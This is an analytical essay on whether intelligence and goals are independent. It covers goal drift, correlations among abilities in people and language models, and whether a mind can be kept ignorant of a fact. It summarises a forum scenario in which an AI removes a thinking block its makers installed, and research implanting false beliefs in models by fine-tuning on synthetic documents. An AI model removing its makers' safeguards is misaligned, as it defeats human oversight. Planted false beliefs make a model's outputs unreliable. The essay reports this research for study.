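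Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes centuries to run. Shares in the three possible answers cost 50, 40 and 30 cents. A trader can sell one of each for $1.20, knowing that he will eventually owe $1 on exactly one of them. To stop traders from repeating this on similar programs forever, the algorithm has to learn to make such prices add up to about $1, long before anyone knows the answers. It similarly learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, if it has no quick way to predict the digit.

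Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements it can neither prove nor refute. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of a share in such a statement ends up strictly between $0 and $1. If the price fell towards zero, a trader with one dollar could buy a share when it dropped below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. She would never spend more than her dollar, but she would own more and more shares that might each pay $1.

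Two versions of the algorithm can settle on different prices for such a statement, and Taylor takes this as evidence against convergence. (She writes that the final probability can be anything, which is slightly too strong, since it can't be 0 or 1 and has to fit the prices of related statements.) But the prices also change as the algorithm makes them consistent with one another, and nobody can say in advance which statements will remain unsettled. So the algorithm has no separate part that further reasoning leaves unchanged. Taylor then imagines adding a symbol for utility to the algorithm's language. Its estimates of what is valuable would change in the same way, becoming more consistent over time without converging on one predetermined answer.

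However, a builder doesn't have to put the goal inside the market. The algorithm could estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce, and a separate fixed rule could pick the plan with the highest estimate. The estimates would improve while the rule stayed the same. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm is not a decision-making algorithm and that it is impractical. Their guarantees also concern the long run. Someone could ruin every price on day 23 and the market would still meet their definition, so the definition puts few limits on a mind's beliefs or goals on any particular day.

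Taylor answers that even with a separate goal, two such minds could disagree forever about the unsettled statements and so behave differently. That is possible, but if both want paperclips, they disagree about how to get the most of them, and Yudkowsky's strong thesis already makes an exception for the difficulty of working out how to achieve a goal.

### When a goal's concepts disappear

A goal can also lose its meaning. Some physicians once tried to balance four humours in the body, but later medicine abandoned the idea of humours. A physician who wanted to balance them only to help his patients recover could switch to better methods, while one who wanted balanced humours for their own sake would have had nothing left to pursue.

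de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes the same problem for machines. An agent's ontology is its list of what exists. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. Its ontology then changes to a quantum one, in which atoms are no longer basic or even clearly defined objects. Before the agent can act on its goal, it needs some way of applying the goal to the new description of the world.

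He proposes translating each state in the new model into states of the old one and using the old utilities. The best translation is the one that makes each model as good as possible at predicting what happens in the other. He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then discovers that there are five positions. His program matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

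The same table gives a less tidy result for a different goal. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, it would now value the second position fully and the third about half as much. Nothing in the old goal called for that partial value. Taylor thinks most changes of theory are like this, because the old picture of the world is seldom just a coarser version of the new one. Fitting one to the other involves some distortion, and any rule for choosing the least bad distortion seems to her more like a preference than a requirement of reason. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

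A theorem about concepts that survive such changes provides a partial reply. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two widely separated parts of a gas that has settled to one temperature. Either part alone is enough to work out the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed state of one part provides no further information about the other. They prove that when a concept has both properties, every other model that makes the same predictions about the two parts, and fully explains the connection between them, must contain enough information to recover the concept. They also prove that, without further assumptions, only concepts with both properties are guaranteed to be recoverable in this way.

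De Blanc's example is less worrying than it looks because temperature is what his agent cares about. An agent that wanted each atom in a particular place would find it much harder to translate its goal. The theorem doesn't help where the two models disagree about the relevant observations, and many situations contain no concept like temperature. It also guarantees only that a translation exists, so the agent still has to find and use it.

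Changes of ontology threaten the survival of particular goals as a mind learns, but they don't undermine the weak thesis. Taylor suggests that paperclips are a natural thing to care about at roughly human intelligence and become less natural above it. But a physicist can easily find a paperclip on her desk, and a superintelligence would presumably find one more easily still. Better physics makes it harder to say what counts as a paperclip mostly in borderline cases. Even if an agent can't translate its old goal into the new theory, somebody could still write a new goal, wise or foolish, in that theory's terms.

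### The cost of a replaceable goal

In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Beren Millidge argues that keeping an agent's goal separate from its knowledge takes a lot of computation. He has in mind an agent with a model of the world, a planner and a reward function. The model predicts what each plan would lead to, the reward function scores the results, and the planner picks the plan with the best score. Replacing only the reward function gives the agent a new goal.

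The alternative is a trained policy, which runs once per decision and goes more or less straight from a situation to an action because training has already built the goal into it. With ten possible actions at each step, a planner that considered every sequence of six actions would have a million plans to score. More efficient planners skip most of these, but planning at every step still takes a lot of computation.

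A system that learns only what its current goal requires can be harder to adapt to a new one. If trainers reward a warehouse robot only for fetching parcels quickly, it may never learn anything about their colours. When the manager later wants the red ones first, the robot may need new training, whereas a planner with a full model of the warehouse needs only a new reward function. This is a real link between goals and knowledge, but the robot's goal limits what it knows, which is the reverse of the value claim that knowledge limits the goal.

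Readers objected that the orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible. Millidge agrees that his point concerns agents that can switch goals while running, and that whether a builder could make an agent for any goal is a separate question. For example, someone could train one robot to hurry and another to sort by colour. His argument is therefore about what people are likely to build, and it gives a reason not to expect every AI to have a goal that someone can remove and replace.

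General intelligence may make it easier to separate goals from intelligence, though. A mind that has to cope with unfamiliar problems can't discard everything its present goal doesn't need, because it can't predict what it will need later, just as archaeologists couldn't have known they would need to know about solar storms. Once it keeps all that knowledge, it needs fewer extra resources to pursue a new goal. Language models seem to fit this pattern. One respondent to Millidge points out that they can pursue more or less any goal a person might plausibly have, and the same model will argue either side of a debate on request.

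### How strong the link is

Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about three degrees apart, which makes them almost diagonal. One of her readers suggested 60 degrees. Taylor admits she isn't sure what question she is answering, and measuring the angle would seem to require a scale for how different two goals are.

Taylor's arguments most strongly support the claim that particular goals may be hard to keep as a mind becomes more intelligent. This is a serious objection to the strong thesis if keeping a goal is part of having it. None of her arguments refutes the weak thesis, and she herself thinks something like a paperclip maximiser is probably possible.

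*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, endorses Taylor's point about beliefs and values and grants that very strange minds could exist. It objects to the assumption that a stupid goal would stay the same while an AI kept reflecting on it and improving itself. The essay says arguments for catastrophe usually need this assumption, and some do. But an AI whose goals kept changing could be dangerous at every stage if none of the new goals left enough room for people.

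Taylor thinks that a superintelligence couldn't share the values humans have now, because those values belong to a human picture of the world that it would have outgrown. If she is right, an AI given exactly its builders' values would still lose some of them as it learned. She doesn't claim that the changes would be improvements.

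## Whether abilities rise together

A mind's abilities might depend on one another, as the ability claim implies, even if its goals can vary freely. Psychologists have studied for more than a century whether people's abilities rise together, and AI researchers now have similar data on language models. Yudkowsky argued in a 2021 written exchange with Ngo that we should expect abilities to rise together.

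### Old faculties and new tasks

People have brain regions for vision and for controlling movement, but none that evolved for designing cars, so they design cars with faculties that evolved for other purposes. Yudkowsky thinks people prove theorems in the same way, by reusing abilities that helped their ancestors chip handaxes and deal with one another. If so, whatever makes a machine excellent at proving theorems may also bring it close to being good at making things and manipulating people. A system trained to drive red cars superbly would not be helpless in a blue one, because the two tasks have almost everything in common.

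Engineering and manipulation have less in common than driving cars of different colors. Paint doesn't affect how a car handles, but a swindler has to predict what his victim will believe, which isn't necessary for calculating the load on a beam. The argument that the two abilities rise together therefore depends on how much the tasks share, and Yudkowsky admits that he has had little luck explaining why he thinks they share so much.

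Ngo thinks that whether abilities rise together depends on training. Evolution did very little to prepare human brains for science, so he expects a machine as good as Einstein at science to be easier to build than one as good as humans at the things they evolved to do. He thinks an AI trained on experiments that last a few hours or days might analyse data brilliantly but forget what it was doing after a week, because its training never rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky partly agrees. He thinks a machine might prove a famous open conjecture by combining a huge number of shallow patterns with a great deal of search, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He is much more doubtful that this approach would work for science that involves forming hypotheses about the world and planning experiments to test them.

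One reader of the exchange asked whether humans could have done mathematics without reusing faculties that evolved for something else. Evolution never selected our ancestors for proving theorems, so any evolved creature that proves them must reuse such faculties, even if a machine built for mathematics would not need them. Humans therefore show only that reuse is one way to do mathematics.

Machines are better evidence, because their makers could have built them either way. The economist Robin Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many domains. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could handle many kinds of tasks, even though its design was simpler than Yudkowsky had thought necessary. But Google DeepMind's AlphaFold shows that a system can excel at one scientific task without gaining other abilities. It became far better than earlier programs at predicting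 the shapes of proteins and didn't learn to do anything else.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* defends a more extreme view, that a system can't be a genius engineer without also being a genius schemer. On this view, a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, just as a computer either is or isn't Turing-complete, meaning able to run any program given enough time and memory. But a laptop can be Turing-complete without understanding people. Someone still has to write the program, and the machine might take a thousand years to work out what a person sees at a glance. The analogy gives some reason to think that a general mind could learn about people, but much less reason to think that it already understands them.

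Yudkowsky also believes that minds can have almost any combination of abilities. This is compatible with his argument about shared faculties because it concerns every mind that someone with enough knowledge could build. He told Ngo that his view of intelligence rules out very little, and that someone with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could write a superintelligence that thinks 2 + 2 = 5. The argument about shared faculties concerns what today's training methods are likely to find first. Training selects for whatever performs well, and it may find one method that solves many problems before it finds a separate method for each. The engineer that is hopeless with people could therefore be possible but unlikely to be produced by any company by accident.

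### Correlations among people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Later researchers have found the same pattern in many cultures and with very different tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives the average correlation between mental tests as about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Psychologists summarise the pattern with a general factor, *g*, a single score for each person that accounts for as much of the differences in test results as possible, usually 40 to 50%.

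With a correlation of this size, a person can still be much better at one ability than another. Suppose that scores on a vocabulary test and a spatial test both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.49. Ines is 3 standard deviations above average in vocabulary, higher than all but about one person in 740. Her expected spatial score is 0.49 × 3 = 1.47 standard deviations above average. The spatial scores of people with her vocabulary score vary around that value with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.49²) = 0.87. An average spatial score is 1.47 / 0.87 = 1.69 of those smaller standard deviations below her expected score, so Ines has about a 5% chance of scoring below average on the spatial test.

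Her chance of being at least 2 standard deviations below average is about 1 in 30,000. So ordinary variation produces plenty of people who are brilliant at one thing and unremarkable at another, but hardly any who are brilliant at one thing and very bad at another.

Whether this applies to other kinds of mind depends on what causes the correlations. Spearman suspected that a common mental energy powers every ability. If he was right, a mind with plenty of it would be strong in every ability. But *g* is only a summary of test scores, and other causes could produce the same scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) mentions several. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test draws on many small mental processes, some of which it shares with other tests. If two test scores are each the sum of 100 independent, equally important processes, and 49 of those processes are shared,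 the scores will correlate at 0.49 even without a general ability.

Han van der Maas and colleagues suggested another cause in 2006, *mutualism*, in which abilities help one another grow. A child who reads well can learn more from a maths book, for example. In a simplified version with two abilities, each person has an endowment for each, K₁ and K₂, and the two endowments are unrelated. The abilities grow until they reach these levels:

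x₁ = K₁ + c·x₂

x₂ = K₂ + c·x₁

The number c measures how much each ability helps the other. Solving the equations gives x₁ = (K₁ + c·K₂) / (1 − c²), and the same for x₂ with the endowments swapped, so each ability depends on both endowments. If the endowments vary equally, the abilities correlate at 2c / (1 + c²). When c is 0.25, the correlation is 0.47, about what psychologists find, even though the abilities have no common cause.

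The equations can also be used to calculate how much a missing ability reduces another. Suppose a person's endowments for engineering and for understanding people are both 100. Each ability then grows to 133. If something keeps her understanding of people at zero, her engineering stops at 100, so she loses a quarter of it. That loss is serious, but someone building a mind could make up for it by raising the engineering endowment to 133. If mutualism is right, abilities rise together because each helps the others develop, and a lopsided mind is possible but needs larger endowments to reach the same level in the abilities it has.

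### People with very uneven abilities

Brain injuries and unusual development can separate abilities much further than you would expect from a bell curve. In *The Mind of a Savant* (1995), Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli described a man named Christopher who could read, write and communicate in at least fifteen languages, but could not look after himself and scored far below average on nonverbal tests. Psychologists call people with such a contrast savants. Other savants have extraordinary gifts for music, drawing or working out which day of the week a date falls on.

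Savants show that a person can excel in one domain without being good at most others. But like Sloman's mathematician, they are too specialised to be strong evidence against the ability claim.

The neurologist Oliver Sacks was closer to a real counterexample. He wrote celebrated books about his patients, but he was so bad at recognising faces that he once apologised to his own reflection, thinking it was another bearded man. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* uses this condition, prosopagnosia, as evidence about how general intelligence works. If general intelligence is *compact*, a single method serves every domain, and improving it brings gains everywhere. If it is an *ensemble*, many specialised methods work together, as in Drexler's collection of services, and improving one may not improve the others. People with prosopagnosia can usually still recognise objects, and a few people have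 the reverse problem, which suggests that the brain has separate machinery for faces.

The machinery is not completely fixed, because people born blind use visual areas of the brain to read braille. Even so, Sacks is a counterexample to the ability claim if recognising faces counts as an important ability. He could work around his problem because voices, clothes and posture also reveal who someone is. An engineer who didn't understand people at all would have no similar workaround, because she wouldn't know what a tone of voice or a gesture meant either.

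### Correlations among language models

Researchers have begun to look for a general factor in language models' test scores. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where people share them, and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. Scores on twelve tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics correlated positively, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the differences between models. Models with more parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, tended to score higher on this factor, with diminishing returns.

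Newer studies find much the same. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the figure at almost 70% and reports signs of up to two more factors. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models and found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variation, but only 19 of the models had scores on all five benchmarks in that analysis.

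This 90% is not directly comparable with the human 40 to 50%, because it comes from fewer tests. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the largest component accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r) / k of the variation. Five tests that correlate at 0.49, as human tests do, would give 59%. Krakauer's 90% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.88. So models' abilities seem to rise together more closely than people's, but the small number of tests exaggerates the difference.

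Krakauer also thinks that specialisation is increasing. On four benchmarks, the largest component fell from 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among models released since September 2024. By then companies had begun training models to reason at length before they answer. But the later group contains only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm the change. If four models had unrelated random scores on four tests, the largest component would average roughly 60%.

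Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI, did a similar analysis in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). He found a large general component and a smaller one on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out. Models that score high on the smaller component are relatively good at tasks that take many actions, such as operating software, and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. Burnham asked whether the general component exists because skills transfer between domains or because companies work on all the domains at once.

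Correlations between abilities can't show whether a mind could have one without the other. Children with bigger feet know more words because both feet and vocabularies grow with age, but that is no reason to think an adult with small feet and a large vocabulary is impossible. Krakauer points out that release dates affect models in a similar way, since early models are bad at everything and recent ones are good at everything. Suppose that two skills share the general progress of the industry but otherwise vary independently, and that the shared part has four times the variance of the independent part. The skills will then correlate at 4/5, or 0.8, across all years, but not at all among models released in the same month.

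Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and companies train them with the well-known benchmarks in mind. The samples leave out specialized programs such as AlphaFold and chess engines, which would score zero on almost every test in these studies. Adding enough of these programs, along with tests of protein structure and chess, would weaken the correlations and might reverse some. Current methods of training language models tend to improve many abilities together, but other methods already produce specialists. Researchers can also remove knowledge from a trained model.

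### Gaps that every model shares

Correlations between test scores can also hide the fact that every model lacks some ability. If every model scores zero on a test, those scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with scores on other tests. A general factor might therefore account for 90% of the differences between models that all lack the same important ability.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and GPT-5, released in 2025, separately on ten domains of ability, each worth ten points. The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results.

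| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Most abilities rose between the two models, but unevenly. The mathematics score rose from 4 to 10, while the score for storing new long-term memories stayed at zero. A new colleague who is told on Monday how a job works will usually remember on Tuesday, but by this measure GPT-5 could not retain such an explanation. People work around this by giving the model a very long text to read each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion". They think the workaround hides the weakness without removing it, and fails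 on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, where the weakest parts limit the power of the whole. Their scores don't fit this comparison well, since a model with no long-term memory got full marks in mathematics. The comparison works better for particular tasks. A lack of long-term memory doesn't matter for a maths problem that fits in one conversation, but it is disastrous for managing a building project.

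After brain surgery in 1953 to treat his epilepsy, Henry Molaison could hardly form any new lasting memories of facts or events. Two years later he scored 112 on an IQ test, which is above average. He had learned to speak, read and reason before the surgery, just as a language model learns almost everything during training. A mind that never had long-term storage could not have learned those things. General ability may therefore need long-term storage to develop, even if some of it remains when that storage is lost.

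Whether GPT-5 counts against the ability claim depends on whether it was generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term AGI for a score of 100%, so no AGI can have a serious gap in any of the ten domains, and the ability claim is true by definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the models Hendrycks and colleagues tested fail because the definition requires matching an educated adult across the whole profile. On a looser definition, there is a reasonable case that GPT-5 was generally intelligent to some degree, and its abilities were very uneven.

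### Choosing an average

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total score can be misleading, because an AI could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting every domain equally. An AI that scored 90% on speed and zero on long-term memory storage would get nine points for speed, although it is hard to call an AI generally intelligent if it can't retain anything new.

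The choice of average also matters. Suppose a mind scores 0.9 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean, which adds the scores and divides by ten, is 0.81. Its geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the tenth root, is 0.

The arithmetic mean suits jobs that each need one domain. If the scores are chances of success, and each job uses a single domain at random, the mind completes 81% of them. If every job needs all ten domains, it completes none. Most jobs are in between. For jobs that need three different domains, the chance of avoiding the missing one is 7/10 and the chance of then succeeding in all three is 0.9³, so the mind completes about 51%. One missing domain in ten therefore lowers the completion rate much more when jobs combine domains.

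Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes an average that penalises unevenness. He uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent p:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati's overall measure is the average of the results for every p from −1 to 1. For an earlier set of GPT-5 scores that totals 58, the geometric mean is 16, the harmonic mean is 0 and the overall measure is 24. GPT-4's overall measure is 7.

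A geometric mean is normally zero if any score is zero. Fourati gets 16 for GPT-5 because he replaces each zero with one millionth of a full score. If he had used one billionth, the result would have been about 8. Nothing about GPT-5 determines which replacement is right, so the exact figure means very little.

He also considers a model like GPT-5 except that it scores 30% on storing memories. The arithmetic mean would rise only from 58 to 61, but the geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55. If most of the work people want from an AI needs long-term memory, the geometric mean is a better guide to how much more useful the new model would be. Otherwise, the arithmetic mean is better.

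Fourati supports his measure by pointing out that GPT-5's best version scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, which is closer to his 24% for GPT-5 than to 58%. That is weak support, because two percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by accident. No average tests the ability claim directly, since the claim is about a mind's weakest important domain. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a profile that is more useful for this purpose, which compares an AI with a sample of people on each of ten mental faculties.

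### How long gaps last

A gap may be only a stage in development. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether an AI can cope with something unfamiliar. The games come without instructions, so the player has to explore and work out the goal and how to reach it. People can solve all of them. A full score also requires efficiency, so a model can score badly either by failing or by taking many more actions than a person would.

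The first version of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that the best leading model scored 0.37% when the games came out in March 2026. A revision in April raised the best score to 0.50%. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reported 30.16% for the Anthropic model of that name, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reported a best score of 62.7% on the same standard setup. Less than six months after a model looked almost incapable of learning new games, its successor was fairly good at it.

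GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games. This one used OpenAI's features for managing the information a model keeps in view. The model was the same in both tests, so the 37-point difference came from how the harness handled information. The lower score is a better measure of what the model can do by itself. Customers use a model together with its software, so the higher score may be a better measure of what a company can build.

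The scores show that language models can learn unfamiliar games. But the March models scored below 1% on games that people can solve, even though they could already write programs and solve difficult maths problems, so great ability in some domains doesn't guarantee even modest ability in all of them.

The speed of the change doesn't show that general intelligence closes gaps by itself. A public test with scores near zero is an obvious target, and companies may have trained their models on similar games. Broader improvements in reasoning may also have helped, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed. If targeted training caused most of the improvement, gaps that nobody measures could last much longer. The score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero from GPT-4 to GPT-5, over more than two years of rapid progress elsewhere, even though people knew about the problem.

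How long a gap in an AI's abilities lasts therefore depends partly on whether anyone notices it, wants to close it and knows how. If an AI that worked as an engineer misunderstood every client, it would lose its maker money from the first day, and the maker would want to teach it about people. But a maker that wanted the AI to be ignorant of people, perhaps so that it would be worse at manipulating them, would have a reason to leave the gap open.

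## Whether a capable mind can have a gap or a false belief in its knowledge

Not teaching an AI a fact may not be enough to keep it ignorant of that fact, because it might work it out from other facts it knows. In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) asks how anyone could build an AI that predicted the rest of the world very well but neither knew nor cared what was in your basement. An *epistemic exclusion* is his term for a limit that stops an AI from modelling some part of physical or mathematical reality, or allows it only crude models of that part.

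Suppose the basement contains a freezer. An AI that predicts your electricity bill will do better if it allows for a load that runs day and night and rises a little in hot weather. Its makers could delete everything labelled "basement" and still leave this load in its calculations. Yudkowsky expects simple solutions to fail like this, by producing something that does the same job as a model of the basement without technically being one.

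### A mathematician who never learns about 333

Yudkowsky's other example is a very good mathematician that never knows or cares whether 333 is prime. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. 333 isn't prime, and the table lists four ways to find that out. The builder can't block any of them without also blocking something else.

| Route | How it works | What else the builder has to block |
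|---|---|---|
| Sum of the digits | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, so 9 divides 333 | The same rule for nearby numbers. The digits of 334 add up to 10, so 334 is 1 more than a multiple of 9 |
| 3 × 111 | 3 × (100 + 10 + 1) = 300 + 30 + 3 | Multiplying a sum term by term, and nearby results such as 3 × 112 = 336 |
| 9 × 37 | 10 × 37 − 37 = 370 − 37 | Multiplying by 9 as "ten times, minus one" |
| A third of 999 | 900, 90 and 9 each divide by 3 | Ordinary division by 3, and the link between 1/3 and 0.333… |

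Deleting the digit rule wouldn't be enough, because the mathematician could rediscover it. 100 is 99 + 1 and 10 is 9 + 1, so 333 is three 99s, three 9s and a remaining 9, all multiples of 3. There are also many other ways to show that 333 is not prime. Exactly one of any three consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 3, so anyone who knows that 331 and 332 are not multiples of 3 can work out that 333 is. Someone who knows that there are 67 primes below 335, and can list 67 without using 333, can also conclude that 333 is not prime.

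The builder could instead add a filter that stops any calculation about to reveal a factor of 333. The filter would have to recognise the number in every form, including 18² + 3² and the binary 101001101. It would have to work out a third of 999 before it could determine whether to block that calculation, so the machine as a whole would still contain the answer.

Teaching the mathematician that 333 *is* prime would do more damage. If a prime is the product of two positive whole numbers, one of them must be 1. Since 3 × 111 = 333, either 3 = 1 or 111 = 1. Subtracting 1 from both sides gives 2 = 0 or 110 = 0, and dividing by 2 or 110 gives 1 = 0. Multiplying both sides by any number then proves that this number is 0. A mathematician who drew every consequence of the belief could no longer do arithmetic. No physical mind draws every consequence of its beliefs, so the mathematician might manage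 for a while, but would have to keep stopping before reaching a contradiction that schoolchildren can find.

Few facts about primes are needed in as many other calculations as this one. A mathematician could be wrong for life about whether a 60-digit number that nobody has ever written down is prime, because no other calculation is likely to need the answer.

### Crude models of people

Yudkowsky saw practical uses for such exclusions. His *behaviorist genie* is a hypothetical AI that carries out tasks and understands matter and technology very well, but models minds only in a few crude ways that its makers have approved. It resembles the engineer who designs superb bridges without understanding people, except that its makers intend the gap. The gap would make it hard for the genie to manipulate its programmers, and would prevent it from simulating a person in so much detail that the simulation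 might itself suffer.

Yudkowsky concedes that most practical reasons for excluding a subject from a mind's knowledge require only enough ignorance of it, not total ignorance combined with perfect prediction of everything else. A genie that designs staircases could treat people as weights of up to 150 kilograms that take about two steps a second. This model of people would be good enough for designing most staircases but useless for flattery. However, the genie could contribute little to psychology, and its makers couldn't rely on it to work out what they really wanted.

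An AI clever enough to study itself might also discover the gap and want to close it. The forum post *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* imagines an AI whose makers have blocked it from thinking about distant superintelligences, in case these could influence it. The AI notices that its thoughts always stop at the same place. It reasons that its makers probably put the block there to protect it, but that a hostile superintelligence posing as them could have done the same, so it removes the block to make sure. The post describes only one scenario and notes that there are obvious objections to generalising from it. For instance, an AI that trusted its makers might leave the block alone. Still, the scenario explains why Yudkowsky says a lasting exclusion needs an AI that doesn't *want* to model the excluded subject.

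### Editing one fact

Nobody has built a behaviorist genie, but researchers have given language models false beliefs and tested what else changed. Early methods altered a model's internal numbers to replace one fact with another. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the facts that depend on the edited one change with it. For example, a model that learns Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should conclude that Jack is Lily-Rose Depp's brother.

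The researchers made thousands of edits and tested each with an average of about 20 to 25 questions. They counted only edits that had worked, and only questions for which the model already had the other facts it needed. The editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy. The models usually did better when the researchers left them unedited and began the question with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. This improved accuracy by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. So the models could often reason from a new fact when it was in the prompt, but the editing methods didn't connect it to the models' stored knowledge.

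The results were worse for facts with many connections. Cohen and colleagues compared edits about randomly chosen subjects, which had an average of 13 facts each in the Wikidata database, with edits about popular subjects, which had an average of 115. On the model GPT-J, one editing method got 53.8% of the logical consequences right for random subjects but 5.5% for popular ones.

When the researchers examined samples of the edited models' wrong answers, at most 32% were the old answer. In the rest, the models gave a different wrong answer or said that the answer was unknown. An edit could therefore damage knowledge related to a fact without making that knowledge consistent with the edit. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) suggests that such side effects follow correlations inside the model, which can differ from what people consider related. If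 so, the number of links a fact has in an encyclopedia is only a rough measure of how connected it is in a model.

### Building a world around a false belief

These models are now very old, and researchers have since found a better way to implant a belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) described a world in which a false claim was true, including its background and consequences. They had a language model write many kinds of documents from that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

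They implanted 24 false facts of four kinds, one at a time. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Others concerned earlier events, such as a golfer's decision in 2022. "Subtle" falsehoods sounded plausible but were technically wrong, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. "Egregious" ones contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law.

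A model can repeat a sentence without using it elsewhere, so the researchers tested whether each belief affected other tasks. They trained one model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. They asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Models used most of the implanted beliefs consistently in practical tasks and in reasoning several steps away from the belief, but they used the egregious ones less reliably.

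The researchers also challenged the beliefs by telling a model that its training had included something false and asking it to answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered belief only slightly. When another model spent four turns pointing out contradictions, the first model usually kept its belief and often argued back. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in tests on a different model, Qwen3-32B, which sometimes recalled that people usually recommend 350°F and still settled on 450°F.

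Gravity was harder, because an inverse-cube law conflicts with many facts that a model learns from reading a lot of astronomy. Under the real law, doubling the distance from the Sun cuts the Sun's pull to a quarter, but an inverse-cube law would cut it to an eighth. A planet's year would then grow with the square of its distance. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, so if Earth's year stayed the same, Jupiter's would last 5.2² = 27 years instead of 12. Planets would also need exactly the right speed to stay in orbit, since even a small nudge could send one spiralling into the Sun or away from it.

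The fine-tuned model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when the researchers showed it a passage stating the law and asked what was wrong with the passage. The model kept using the law in one kind of task and rejecting it in another, whereas David Lewis corrected his beliefs about Princeton once he put them together.

Slocum and colleagues also tested the models with probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. Probes trained to tell ordinary true statements from false ones classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, but did so less often for egregious claims. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to find the false ones. These probes identified most of the false facts, but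 missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

This is the best evidence so far that a language model can hold a false belief and use it much as it uses real knowledge. But the experiment doesn't show how much a fact's connections to other facts matter, because the egregious facts were both implausible and well connected. A better test would implant claims that were equally hard to believe but differed in how much else depended on them. The easiest class, false claims about recent events, was also too easy, because the model often favoured the false version before any of this training.

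When training a model to hold a false belief, the consistency of the false documents may matter as much as their number. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on biology texts that another model had rewritten, one by one, to be wrong. The false texts didn't reliably suppress the models' real knowledge. The researchers suspect that the separately written falsehoods didn't form a coherent belief, and that the texts may also have helped the models guess answers on the tests.

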